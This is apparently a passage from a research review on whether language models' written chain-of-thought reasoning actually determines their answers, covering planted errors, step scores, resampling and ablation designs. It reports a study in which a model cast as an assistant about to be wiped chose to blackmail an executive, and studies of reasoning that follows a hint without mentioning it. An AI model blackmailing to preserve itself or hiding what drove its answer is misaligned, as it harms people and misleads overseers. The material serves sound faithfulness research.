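Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied planted errors in more detail. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in at least three steps. They corrupted one step in its reasoning, either a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. On mathematics problems they changed a number or swapped an operation. On other tasks they inserted misleading text, such as a confident wrong answer or a reversed conclusion. They repeated the experiment on two other models.

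The table shows how often the error reached the final answer, with the model's normal accuracy in brackets. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains reasoning tasks on which earlier models did badly.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
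| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, errors in the written reasoning carried through to the answer more often on tasks the model found harder. Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning goes from decorative on easy tasks to "load-bearing" on hard ones.

The 40.9% figure is probably too high. Two people checked a sample of continuations by hand and judged that 40% of the supposed errors they saw from BIG-Bench Hard were correct answers that the automatic scoring had missed. In a small random sample, they found rates of 0% for GSM8K, 15% for MMLU and 24% for BIG-Bench Hard, so the order is the same but the gaps are smaller.

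#### The same corruption on easy and hard tasks

The comparison across tasks changes both the task and the type of corruption, because only GSM8K received numerical errors. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations on Gemma, using multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard as the hard task.

| Type of corruption | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
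| Misleading text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

With either type of corruption, the error reached the answer more often on the harder task. Jia and Mu also fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation this model explained, and corruption type for 0.8%.

Those percentages understate how much the type of corruption matters. On multistep arithmetic, numerical errors got through 45.9 points more often than misleading text. Misleading text got through there less than half as often as it did across BIG-Bench Hard, so by that measure multistep arithmetic is one of the easier tasks in the collection. To get through, an error apparently has to damage something that the remaining steps need, as a changed number does in a long sum.

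The MMLU subjects give cleaner evidence on the effect of difficulty, because they share one format and one set of corruptions. Errors carried through to the answer in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology, where Gemma's accuracy was 93%, and in 52.2% of cases in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%. The size of a numerical error hardly mattered, since adding 1 to a number did about as much harm as doubling it.

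Earlier errors reached the answer somewhat more often. Those a quarter of the way through did so in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for those three quarters of the way through. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar procedure, corrupting a step and cutting the rest, to find where in a chain a step has the most influence.

#### What a wrong answer means

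A wrong answer after a planted error shows that the text can affect the answer, but not that the model followed the content of the corrupted step. A model that only just gets a question right might change its answer after any edit. Jia and Mu checked whether words found only in the corrupted step reappeared in the continuation. These words reappeared more often when the answer was wrong than when the model had ignored the error, but on BIG-Bench Hard the shares were only 1.7% and 0.8%.

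*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a stricter test. It rewrites one reasoning step to name something else, so that the step implies a different, known answer. It then replaces the model's activations over the original step with those from the rewritten one. The test counts the step as used only if the model switches to that particular answer. By this standard, the usual text-editing test overstates how much models use their reasoning.

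The same paper compares two models and finds that the weaker one's reasoning became mere narration as tasks got harder, which seems to contradict Jia and Mu. Both findings could be true if corrupted text disrupts a weak model on hard tasks but the model can't work out exactly what follows from the altered step.

#### The reasoning-trained model

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained on reasoning from the much larger R1. Errors in its reasoning rarely carried over into its answers, least often on MMLU, where its accuracy was highest. Jia and Mu attribute this to checking learned in reasoning training.

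The result could also have another explanation. This model deliberates at length before writing up its solution in numbered steps, and Jia and Mu corrupted only the write-up. If the earlier deliberation was still in the model's input, the model could have taken the right answer from there, and the result would be weak evidence about whether the deliberation itself mattered.

### Ignoring an error or repairing it

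In one of Jia and Mu's examples, the correct step is that someone with 5 apples buys 3 more, which makes 8. In the corrupted step, she buys 7 more, which makes 12. If the model continues with "So she has 8 apples total", they count the error as ignored. If it writes "Wait, the problem says she buys 3, not 7", they count the error as corrected. A language model did most of this sorting. On GSM8K, Gemma supposedly ignored the error in 94.5% of cases and corrected it in 1.6%.

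The split between the two categories depended heavily on the sorting instructions. When Jia and Mu re-sorted the 15,336 continuations with surviving answers under four different sets of instructions, the share classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

Silent recoveries can be classified in two ways. In one case, the planted step said that not(True) is True, and the model then treated not(True) as False without comment. Under the original instructions, this is a correction because the model used the right value, but the two human annotators counted such cases as ignoring the error. They agreed on 97.4% of 500 continuations, so people can apply the distinction consistently to the text. But they can't tell from the text whether the model detected the error internally.

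There is a deeper problem, which better labels would not fix. Neither kind of recovery shows that the model had no use for the intact step. Consider three ways a model might treat the step about the apples:

| What the model does | Answer after the intact step | Answer after the corrupted step |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the step without checking it | 8 | 12 |
| Uses the step if it fits the question, and otherwise recalculates | 8 | 8 |
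| Never uses the step | 8 | 8 |

The second model takes its answer from the intact step, but the test can't distinguish it from the third. A cashier who overrules a £1,000 price tag on a loaf of bread may still rely on other price tags. An explicit correction is evidence against the third description, since the model can hardly correct a step it hasn't read.

Jia and Mu write that if the model recovers, the written reasoning "did not causally determine the output". This is true of the corrupted step in the edited run, but not necessarily of the intact step in the original run. The model can work out the answer again from the question, which is still in its input while it continues the text. Jia and Mu say that continuing the text prevents this, unlike asking for the answer in a separate turn. The model could recover in the same way from the altered numbers in the experiment by Scalena and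 colleagues.

*RFEval* (2026) uses a somewhat wider criterion, counting planted reasoning as influential if it changes either the answer or the position that the model's later reasoning supports. A model that corrects the planted error and then argues as before could still count as uninfluenced.

An answer can also survive an edit because the edit left intact whatever the model was using. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) took finished reasoning, rearranged it in various ways and had a model answer from the result. In one set-up with 1,500 questions, accuracy was 49.9% without the reasoning and 84.2% with it. Accuracy was still 83.5% when the sentences were shuffled, and 69.6% when all the words were. Encyclopedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit. Someone who tested only sentence order might conclude that the model ignores its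 reasoning, even though the reasoning raised accuracy by 34 points.

### A score for each step

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) try to catch steps that matter only when other support is missing. They test each step twice, once with the earlier reasoning intact and once with the numbers in that reasoning altered. Each time, they measure how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes when they shift the step's own numbers by up to 3, or delete the step if it has no numbers. To measure confidence, they force the model to answer straight after the step.

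Let p(c, s) be that confidence, where c is 1 if the earlier reasoning is intact and s is 1 if the step is intact. The score is the average size of the two differences:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\,|p(1,1) - p(1,0)| + |p(0,1) - p(0,0)|\,\Big)$$

Suppose that with the earlier reasoning intact, altering a step lowers the confidence only from 0.98 to 0.97. With the earlier reasoning altered, altering the step lowers it from 0.60 to 0.20. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.40)/2 = 0.205. The first condition alone would have made the step look useless, because the intact earlier reasoning compensated for the altered step.

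Zhao and colleagues treat a step as decorative if its score is at most 0.005, meaning that the two differences add up to no more than one percentage point. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored that low, as did about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6, which has around a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B worked on harder competition problems, only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3.

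The scores do predict which steps the model can do without. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps and made it answer from the rest. Its accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps instead.

The most convincing cases involve self-checks. Sometimes the researchers altered the earlier steps but left in place a check that contained the right result, and the model still gave a wrong answer. Steering the activations over the check made the model recover the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases.

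Zhao and colleagues call their method approximate and warn that it may miss some causal pathways. It also focuses on mathematics. Because it relies on forced answers, it would probably give a low score to a sentence like the thirteenth in the base-16 problem, which starts a calculation but doesn't yet change what the model would answer.

Altered steps can also be too strange to show much about whether a model uses the original ones. In one example, a model had simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checked the result. The researchers' random changes made the check nonsensical, replacing a 1 with a 4 and adding a fifth power. The model's confidence changed by less than one part in 100 billion. The model may never have used the check, or it may have ignored the altered line because it was obviously garbled.

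### Sentences the model might have written itself

Resampling avoids garbled lines by having the model write the replacement. Bogdan and colleagues go back to the point just before a sentence and let the model continue from there 100 times. They keep the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning, and compare the final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the original sentence S. If T stands for a replacement with a different meaning and a for a possible answer, the importance of S is

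$$\text{importance}(S) = \sum_a p(a \mid T)\,\ln\frac{p(a \mid T)}{p(a \mid S)}$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions differ more. If the model gets a question right 80% of the time with the original sentence and 40% of the time with a different one, and gives the same wrong answer whenever it is wrong, the importance is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

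They applied this to 20 chains of thought on difficult mathematics problems by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered something had the most influence under resampling, while calculations had the most under forced answering. This difference makes sense because once the model has a plan, it will nearly always write the calculation the plan calls for. Resampling the calculation therefore changes little, even though the model may be unable to answer without it.

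A low score from resampling is weak evidence that a sentence is unnecessary, because the model may write the same content a few sentences later or reach the answer another way. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully deal with these alternative routes.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) handles the reappearing content by resampling again each time it returns. In the main scenario, the model plays a company's AI assistant that is about to be wiped and has discovered an executive's affair. In the runs studied, the model decided to blackmail him. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them hardly affected the decision. Plans for the blackmail were harder to remove and mattered more. Part of that difference comes from the method itself, since a run in which no such plan ever appears is unlikely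 to end in blackmail.

#### Why a hand edit is different

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to discourage the blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. These sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in another context, and they had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences of similar meaning that the model produced at that point had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the blackmail.

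The model has no record of who wrote a sentence, so the same words in the same place would have the same effect whoever wrote them. But inserted sentences and the model's own can differ in how well they fit the preceding text. In one run, the model had just noted that only one person could start the wipe and that it required his passcode. The researchers inserted "But I'm not sure", which didn't follow from anything there, and the model carried on with the emails as if the sentence weren't there. In another run, the model speculated that someone else might have the passcode, then wrote "However, that's speculative" itself and moved on to a different plan.

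When a hand edit fails to change the answer, the reason may be a flaw in the edit. A flawed edit can also change the answer. When Jia and Mu inserted confident wrong answers into Llama's reasoning on GSM8K, 97.7% of the continuations were empty, because the model treated the inserted answer as its final answer and stopped.

On mathematics problems, however, handwritten insertions affected the text that followed more often than the model's own sentences did. They had no effect in 9.2% of cases, compared with 32.3% for the model's sentences. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. If so, their criticism applies less to planted arithmetic errors than to edited arguments, such as the misleading versions that Cox and colleagues used.

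Planting a contradiction is closer to a test of commitment than resampling is, because it shows whether the answer stays the same after reasoning the model would probably never write. Resampling shows how the answer varies across reasoning the model would plausibly write.

#### Moving the text to another prompt

Another experiment in *Thought Branches* keeps the reasoning text but removes a hint that influenced it. The researchers found 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", made a model choose a wrong answer more often. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the first part of that chain of thought, and let it continue.

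The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the text was moved, and the increase was usually gradual. The prompt no longer contained the hint, so its influence must have come through the text. This is the effect of the text alone from the previous section, p(0,1) − p(0,0), with the hint in place of the edited vector.

Macar and colleagues accept that such reasoning is partly post-hoc, but they prefer to call it "nudged" because the hint biases many small choices that lead to the answer. They chose questions on which the hint worked and picked the chains by hand, so the result doesn't show how common this is. It does show that reasoning can be biased towards an answer from the start and still help to produce it.

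### One easy question and one hard one

Suppose a model answers two questions correctly after reasoning in writing. One is the question about the apples, where the answer is 8. The other is

$$\big((7 \times -4 + 9) - (6 \times 8 - 5)\big) \times (-3 - 2 \times 4) = (-19 - 43) \times (-11) = 682$$

The outcomes below are invented, but those for the planted error match the more common result for Gemma-2-9B on each kind of question.

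| Test | Apples | Long sum |
|---|---|---|
| Force an answer before any reasoning | 8 | 410 |
| Plant an error in the first step and let the model continue | 8, after "5 + 7 = 12" | 649, after "7 × −4 + 9 = −16" |
| Have the model write a different first sentence | 8 | 682 |

The model can't get the answer to the long sum without writing. The planted error also leads it to the particular wrong answer that correct arithmetic gives when starting from −16, which is (−16 − 43) × (−11) = 649. A model merely confused by the edit would be unlikely to reach that number, so the final answer depended on the text.

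The model can solve the apples problem without the reasoning text, and a wrong step in the text doesn't mislead it. But none of the three tests rules out that the model copied the 8 from its own first sentence in the original run.

The last row is the same for both questions, although the model depends on its text for only one of them. When the model starts the long sum with a different sentence, it works out the second bracket before the first, so it still writes the same numbers. If a probe predicted both answers before the reasoning began, the reasoning could still be post-hoc for the apples question, but not for the sum.

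## What would show that a chain of thought is decorative

The tests on the apples question changed only the text. To find out where the model got its answer of 8, researchers also have to remove the early answer.

### Decorative text and working rationalisations

Written reasoning is decorative if it makes no difference to the final answer, both when the model still has its early answer and when it doesn't. The second condition rules out redundant text, from which the model could reach the same final answer if it lost the early one.

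More exactly, let p(e, t) be the probability that the model gives its original answer. Here e is 1 if the early answer is intact and 0 if researchers have ablated it, while t is 1 if the text is intact and 0 if they have replaced it with filler. The text is decorative if, within a stated margin,

$$p(1,1) = p(1,0) \quad \text{and} \quad p(0,1) = p(0,0)$$

A rationalisation is text that a model writes to support an answer it already has. It can be decorative, but it can also be a step through which the early answer affects the final one, as the invented 0.8 in Lindsey and colleagues' trigonometry example may have been.

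### One response, a type of question, or everything

A claim that reasoning is decorative can cover one response, a type of question, or everything a model writes, and each kind of claim requires different evidence.

To show that the reasoning in one response is decorative, researchers need to run the same question many times under each condition, because the answer can stay the same by chance in a single run. To show this for a type of question, they need a random sample that includes questions the model gets wrong and questions where reasoning changes its answer. Cox and colleagues used only correct replies when they replaced the reasoning text, so their results don't cover any task as a whole.

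The general claim is false because the text matters on at least one type of question. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on seven benchmarks. One of these, ProsQA, consists of planning puzzles about invented categories such as "wumpus". Accuracy was near zero without written reasoning and above 94% with it.

The same paper analysed ProsQA replies from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and classified none as faithful, although the model got 98.3% of the puzzles right. The paper's measure compares when the right answer becomes readable inside the model with when it first appears in the text. A model can therefore score badly even when it needs the text to reach the answer, just because the answer becomes readable some steps before the model writes it.

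Evidence that individual steps are decorative also doesn't show that the whole response is. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tested this on addition by preventing a model from attending to parts of its reasoning. Blocking the statement that applies a carried digit disrupted the answer hardly more than blocking a random statement. In the fully trained version of the model, blocking both that statement and the one before it, which often works out the carry, disrupted the answer significantly more than blocking a random pair. Each statement may be dispensable on its own because the other contains the same information.

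Even if 60% of a response's steps seem decorative when tested one at a time, the model may still need some of them. Zhao and colleagues addressed this by removing half of the steps at once. That test is better evidence about the whole response than their scores for single steps.

### A check that finds no error

If deleting a step leaves the answer unchanged, that does not prove the step is decorative. Suppose a model works out that 17 × 6 = 102 and then checks that 102 ÷ 6 = 17. Deleting the check leaves the answer at 102, but if the model had written 112, the check would have failed and the model could have corrected its answer.

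Deleting checks from reasoning that is already right can't show that the checks are decorative. A fair test would be to plant an error earlier in the reasoning, let the model write its own check, and see whether the check catches the error.

Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after their commitment boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effect on the answer, but they warn against concluding that it is useless. They measured only the answer the model gave when forced to answer. The later text might still adjust the model's confidence, help with follow-up questions, or matter if the output is sampled differently. It might also have served a purpose during training that isn't visible in a single run.

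Li and colleagues try to answer the objection about checks. Their most common category is the "confabulated" step, in which a lens shows almost no change in the probability of the right answer. The model's answer never changed during any of the 1,704 such steps in 314 replies. They argue that real checking would have changed the answer at least occasionally.

This result follows almost entirely from how they chose the steps. A check that led to a revision would have changed the probability, so it would not have counted as confabulated. The lens also gave the right answer an average probability of 0.85 during these steps, so in most cases there was probably no error for a check to find.

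Their text-swapping experiment gives better evidence. In 1,733 replies, they replaced one confabulated step with text of the same length from another reply. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a neighbouring or random step. The confabulated steps seem to matter less, but the models could do without almost any other single step too. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. The objection about checks also applies here, because replacing a check does no harm when the work before it is right.

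Li and colleagues also cut the reasoning short at a confabulated step and made the model answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step, but a random cut often comes before the model has worked out the answer. Compared with a cut one or two steps away, the advantage was only 2.8 points. It also depended on the task:

| Benchmark | Advantage over a nearby cut (points) |
|---|---|
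| Logical deduction | +8.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | +7.7 |
| MATH-500 | −0.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | −0.6 |
| PrOntoQA | −4.5 |

At most, these differences support a claim about some types of question. Li and colleagues suggest that on tasks that require heavy computation, the cut removes work the model still needs.

Zhao and colleagues came closer to a fair test when they altered earlier steps but left a correct check in place. There was an error to find, and the models sometimes gave a wrong answer anyway, so in those cases the check failed. But the models only had to read a finished check rather than carry one out.

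### Removing the early answer, the text or both

A better design tests all four combinations of keeping or ablating the early answer and keeping the reasoning text or replacing it with filler.

In the conditions that keep the text, the experimenters first delete every sentence that states the answer. Otherwise the model could copy "so the answer is yes" without using any of the reasoning. The remaining text can still be useful, since accuracy hardly fell when Wang and Wei removed such statements from finished reasoning. In the conditions that replace the text with filler, the filler should be as long as the original text, because a model can also compute at positions that contain nothing meaningful.

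The table shows invented results for a yes/no task. Each figure is the percentage of questions on which the model gives its original answer, so guessing would score 50.

| Role of the text | Both kept | Text replaced | Early answer ablated | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decorative | 96 | 95 | 54 | 50 |
| Redundant | 96 | 95 | 94 | 50 |
| Needed | 96 | 52 | 95 | 50 |

Replacing the text alone doesn't distinguish decorative text from redundant text, because the figure is 95 for both. They differ only after the ablation, when decorative text raises the figure from 50 to 54 and redundant text raises it from 50 to 94. Text that the model needs adds about the same amount with the early answer (44 points) as without it (45 points).

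The last column shows whether the removals worked. If the model still gave its original answer 95% of the time with both removed, it must have reached that answer some other way, such as by working it out again from the question. The other columns would then be hard to interpret.

Averages can also hide differences between questions. If the text were decorative on half of the questions and needed on the other half, the four figures would be 96, 73.5, 74.5 and 50. A model that relied partly on both routes for every question could produce the same figures. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by running each question many times, which is also how they would support a claim about a single response.

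### Letting the model write afresh

The design cannot distinguish reasoning that works out the answer independently from a rationalisation that carries the early answer through to the final one. The model wrote the original text while its early answer was intact. If the early answer shaped that text, replaying the text after the ablation restores the early answer's influence.

To close this gap, researchers can add a condition in which they ablate the early answer and then let the model write new reasoning. The figures here are again invented:

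| Role of the text | Early answer ablated, old text | Early answer ablated, new text |
|---|---|---|
| Works out the answer independently | 95 | 94 |
| Passes on the early answer | 95 | 51 |

In the second row, the old text still leads to the original answer because the model wrote it to support that answer. Without the early answer, the model is as likely to write a case for "no" as for "yes".

Choosing how long the ablation should last in this condition is hard. If it continues while the model writes, it may also erase the conclusion the model reaches by reasoning, because the model may represent that conclusion and the early answer in the same direction. If it ends with the prompt, the model may recompute the early answer from the question as soon as it starts writing. Ending it with the prompt is probably better, as long as researchers check whether the model recomputes the early answer.

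### What would make the result credible

Four checks would help to show that the ablation removed the early answer and nothing else:

- The early answer stays undecodable, even for new probes that researchers train after the ablation.
- Unrelated abilities survive. The model still writes fluently and answers other questions about the same prompt.
- Control edits of the same size, in directions unrelated to the answer, leave the answers unchanged.
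- The sample is large enough to distinguish a small effect from none.

New probes are necessary because removing one direction often leaves others that carry the same information. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested this by removing directions that predict correctness. Removing the first one from GPT-2 lowered a probe's AUC on its training data only from 1.00 to 0.94. After 32 rounds of removal, the AUCs for five models were still between 0.58 and 0.75. Another erasure method lowered all five to about 0.5, so the result depends on the method as well as the model.

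Researchers should use the filler condition to check whether the model recovers its early answer after the ablation. When the text is intact, a model that follows the reasoning should come to represent the answer as it reads, so finding the answer with a probe would not mean that the ablation had failed.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) gives good examples of control edits. It identifies concepts that are active both when a model answers directly and when it reasons in writing, then removes them from each kind of run. One control removes the same number of randomly chosen concepts that are not shared, and another also matches the size of the edit.

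Sample size matters most when the claim is that the text is decorative, because that means showing an effect is close to zero. In the invented results, the important difference is between 54 and 50. With separate samples of 50 questions per condition, the 95% margin of error on that difference would be about 20 points. With 500 questions per condition it would be about 6 points, and a margin of 3 points would take about 2,100. Using the same questions in every condition can reduce both the margin of error and the number of questions needed.

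### An ablation that damaged the text

Li and colleagues ran an ablation in which the model wrote a new response afterwards, and it shows why these checks matter. They took the direction **d** that the output layer uses to score the answer word, and reduced the activation vector **h** along it:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{d}$$

A strength of α = 1 removes the part of **h** that lies along **d**, and higher strengths reverse it. If that part has size 2, strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 10 change it to 0, −4, −8 and −18. Li and colleagues tried all four and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most, which they acknowledge may overstate the effect of any single setting. So the reported results don't show what simply removing the direction does.

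They measured how often a response changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The highest rate was 55% (11 of 20 responses), for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on ProsQA with the edit in layer 55 of 64. With so few responses, that result is compatible with a true rate from about 32% to 77%. On GPQA-Diamond, no rate was above 10% for any model.

Their examples suggest that some of these changes came from damaged writing. At strength 5, one response on ProsQA began coherently but then repeated a fragment of the answer word over and over. At strength 10, another was almost entirely such fragments. A third kept its sentence structure but lost the ends of invented words, so "wumpus" became "wumpu".

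Li and colleagues interpret the damage as a sign that the edit hit the representation of the answer. The edit did affect the model's ability to write the answer word, but that isn't the same as removing an early answer, since a model that had reached the right answer by reasoning could also fail if it could no longer write the word. Li and colleagues report no control direction for this experiment, so it's unclear how much damage any edit of the same size would have done.

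### How much of the design researchers have run

Several studies used parts of the design. Cox and colleagues replaced the text and steered the model towards the opposite answer in separate experiments, but they never removed the early answer. Li and colleagues ablated a direction and, separately, cut or swapped the text. Zhao and colleagues crossed two changes, but both were to the text.

*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) replaces a model's activations over its reasoning and checks whether this does more damage than matched control edits. In some cases the difference was near zero, even though the reasoning looked plausible. The paper interprets these cases as the model bypassing its reasoning, but the result would be the same if the reasoning and the early answer were each enough to produce the final answer, because the experiment left the early answer in place.

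Zaman and Srivastava measure a hint's direct effect on the answer by adding it to the prompt while holding the chain of thought fixed, and its indirect effect through the change it makes to the chain of thought. This is close to the crossed design, with a hint in place of the early answer. But researchers add the hint, so the result doesn't show what happens to an answer the model computes itself.

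*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) comes closest to the four conditions. It computes a model's answer from the prompt and the reasoning together, from the reasoning alone, and from the prompt alone, by blocking the answer's attention to the excluded part. It omits the condition with both blocked, and it hides the whole prompt instead of just the early answer.

They measure how necessary the reasoning is by hiding it and calculating how far the answer probabilities shift, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section. For the invented results above, this measure would be about 0.001 for both decorative and redundant text, and 0.49 for text the model needs. Like replacing the text with dots, it therefore can't distinguish decorative text from redundant text.

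The blind spot may explain an unexpected result from Jia and colleagues. They compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B in 54.3%, so they expected the reasoning to be more necessary for Qwen3-8B, but their measure gave the opposite order. If Qwen3-8B could get the hinted answer from either the prompt or the reasoning, hiding the reasoning would have had little effect. Jia and colleagues suspect the measure is biased and rely mainly on another, which compares how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt and in the reasoning.

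Blocking attention also removes less information than it seems to. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes the problem in models that process images and text. When researchers prevent the answer position from attending to the question, the question's content still reaches it through the tokens in between, which have already attended to the question. The activations over a chain of thought may likewise contain an early answer that appears nowhere in its words, so an answer produced from "the reasoning alone" can still depend on that early answer.

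None of these studies runs all four conditions while ablating the early answer itself, and none adds new text to such a design. It is still unclear whether the written reasoning is decorative or redundant for the near-perfect early answers on anachronisms and social chemistry.

### Models trained to depend on their reasoning

Some researchers train models so that their answers depend more on the steps they write. *LIFT* (2025) replaces a reasoning step with a counterfactual statement and measures how much the log-probability of the original answer falls. If the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. *LIFT* then fine-tunes the model to increase this dependence. *Causal Consistency Regularization* (2025) also alters the reasoning during training and trains the model to change its output in response.

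Jia and colleagues keep the reward the same but change how the model learns from it. In one version, only the activations over the reasoning text contribute directly to changes in the model's weights. They trained a small model on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. During ordinary training, the model followed wrong hints more and more often but seldom mentioned them.

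To find out whether the hint affected the answer through the prompt or through the reasoning text, they changed its value in one or the other and compared how far the answer probabilities moved. With ordinary training, the prompt's influence increasingly dominated. With three of their four methods, the reasoning text had about as much influence as the prompt, or more.

If a probe for the early answer scores the same or lower after such training, that result does not show whether the training worked.

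#### Why an unchanged score doesn't mean failure

Training can change which features a model uses without changing which features it contains. In the hypothetical model with two features, a guess and the conclusion of the written reasoning, suppose the output weights start at (3, 0), so only the guess affects the answers. Training then changes the weights to (0, 3), so only the conclusion affects them. The four answers stay the same, and the probe still decodes the guess with an AUC of 1.0, even though the guess no longer affects the answers.

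In the two-by-two design, successful training could change the figures from 96, 95, 54 and 50 to 96, 52, 95 and 50 while the probe's score stayed at 0.98. The model would still form an early answer, but the final answer would no longer depend on it. The score could also stay the same because the probe was detecting cues in the question, which training doesn't remove.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* found something similar in practice, although the training it studied was not aimed at faithfulness. Probes for carried digits did about equally well on an early and a late version of Olmo-3-7B. But all the versions tested answered more accurately when given the late version's reasoning than when given reasoning from earlier ones. So written reasoning can become more useful while probe scores hardly change.

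The paper also reports attempts to control the carries inside the model. On 64 pairs of problems, its best-known method for finding and swapping the relevant part of the activations produced the expected answer in 1.6% of cases for the early version and 12.5% for the late one. Replacing whole activations never produced the expected answer. Probes could read the carries throughout, but nobody has shown that the model uses this information.

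#### Why a lower score doesn't mean success

Training can lower a probe's score without making the written reasoning any less decorative. It might move the early answer to a direction the old probe doesn't cover, encode it in a way no linear probe can read, or delay it until a few tokens after the colon.

The score also falls if the model becomes less consistent. Suppose a probe decodes the early answer perfectly and the model always gives that answer, so the AUC is 1.0. If training then makes the model give the opposite answer on a random tenth of the questions, the AUC drops to about 0.90, even though the model relies on its reasoning no more than before.

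#### What the design would add

Running the four conditions before and after training would show whether the answer had come to depend on the text. The condition with new text would still be essential, because even in a model trained to follow its stated steps, an early answer could still determine what those steps are. The training could turn a decorative rationalisation into one through which the early answer affects the final one.

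Another result from Jia and colleagues may be an example. They trained a larger model on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong ones. It followed the hints about as often as a model with ordinary training, but its reasoning reflected the hint in about 90% of those cases. Readers could therefore detect the influence more easily, even though the hints still led to wrong answers.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) proposes training a model to depend on every reasoning step by dropping a random step, rewarding the model if its answer changes and penalising it if the answer stays the same. This would penalise a check that finds no error, as well as any step the model could recover from the rest of its reasoning. A model could also earn the reward by making its answers fragile, so a test of such training should include planted errors and measure how often the model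 still corrects them.
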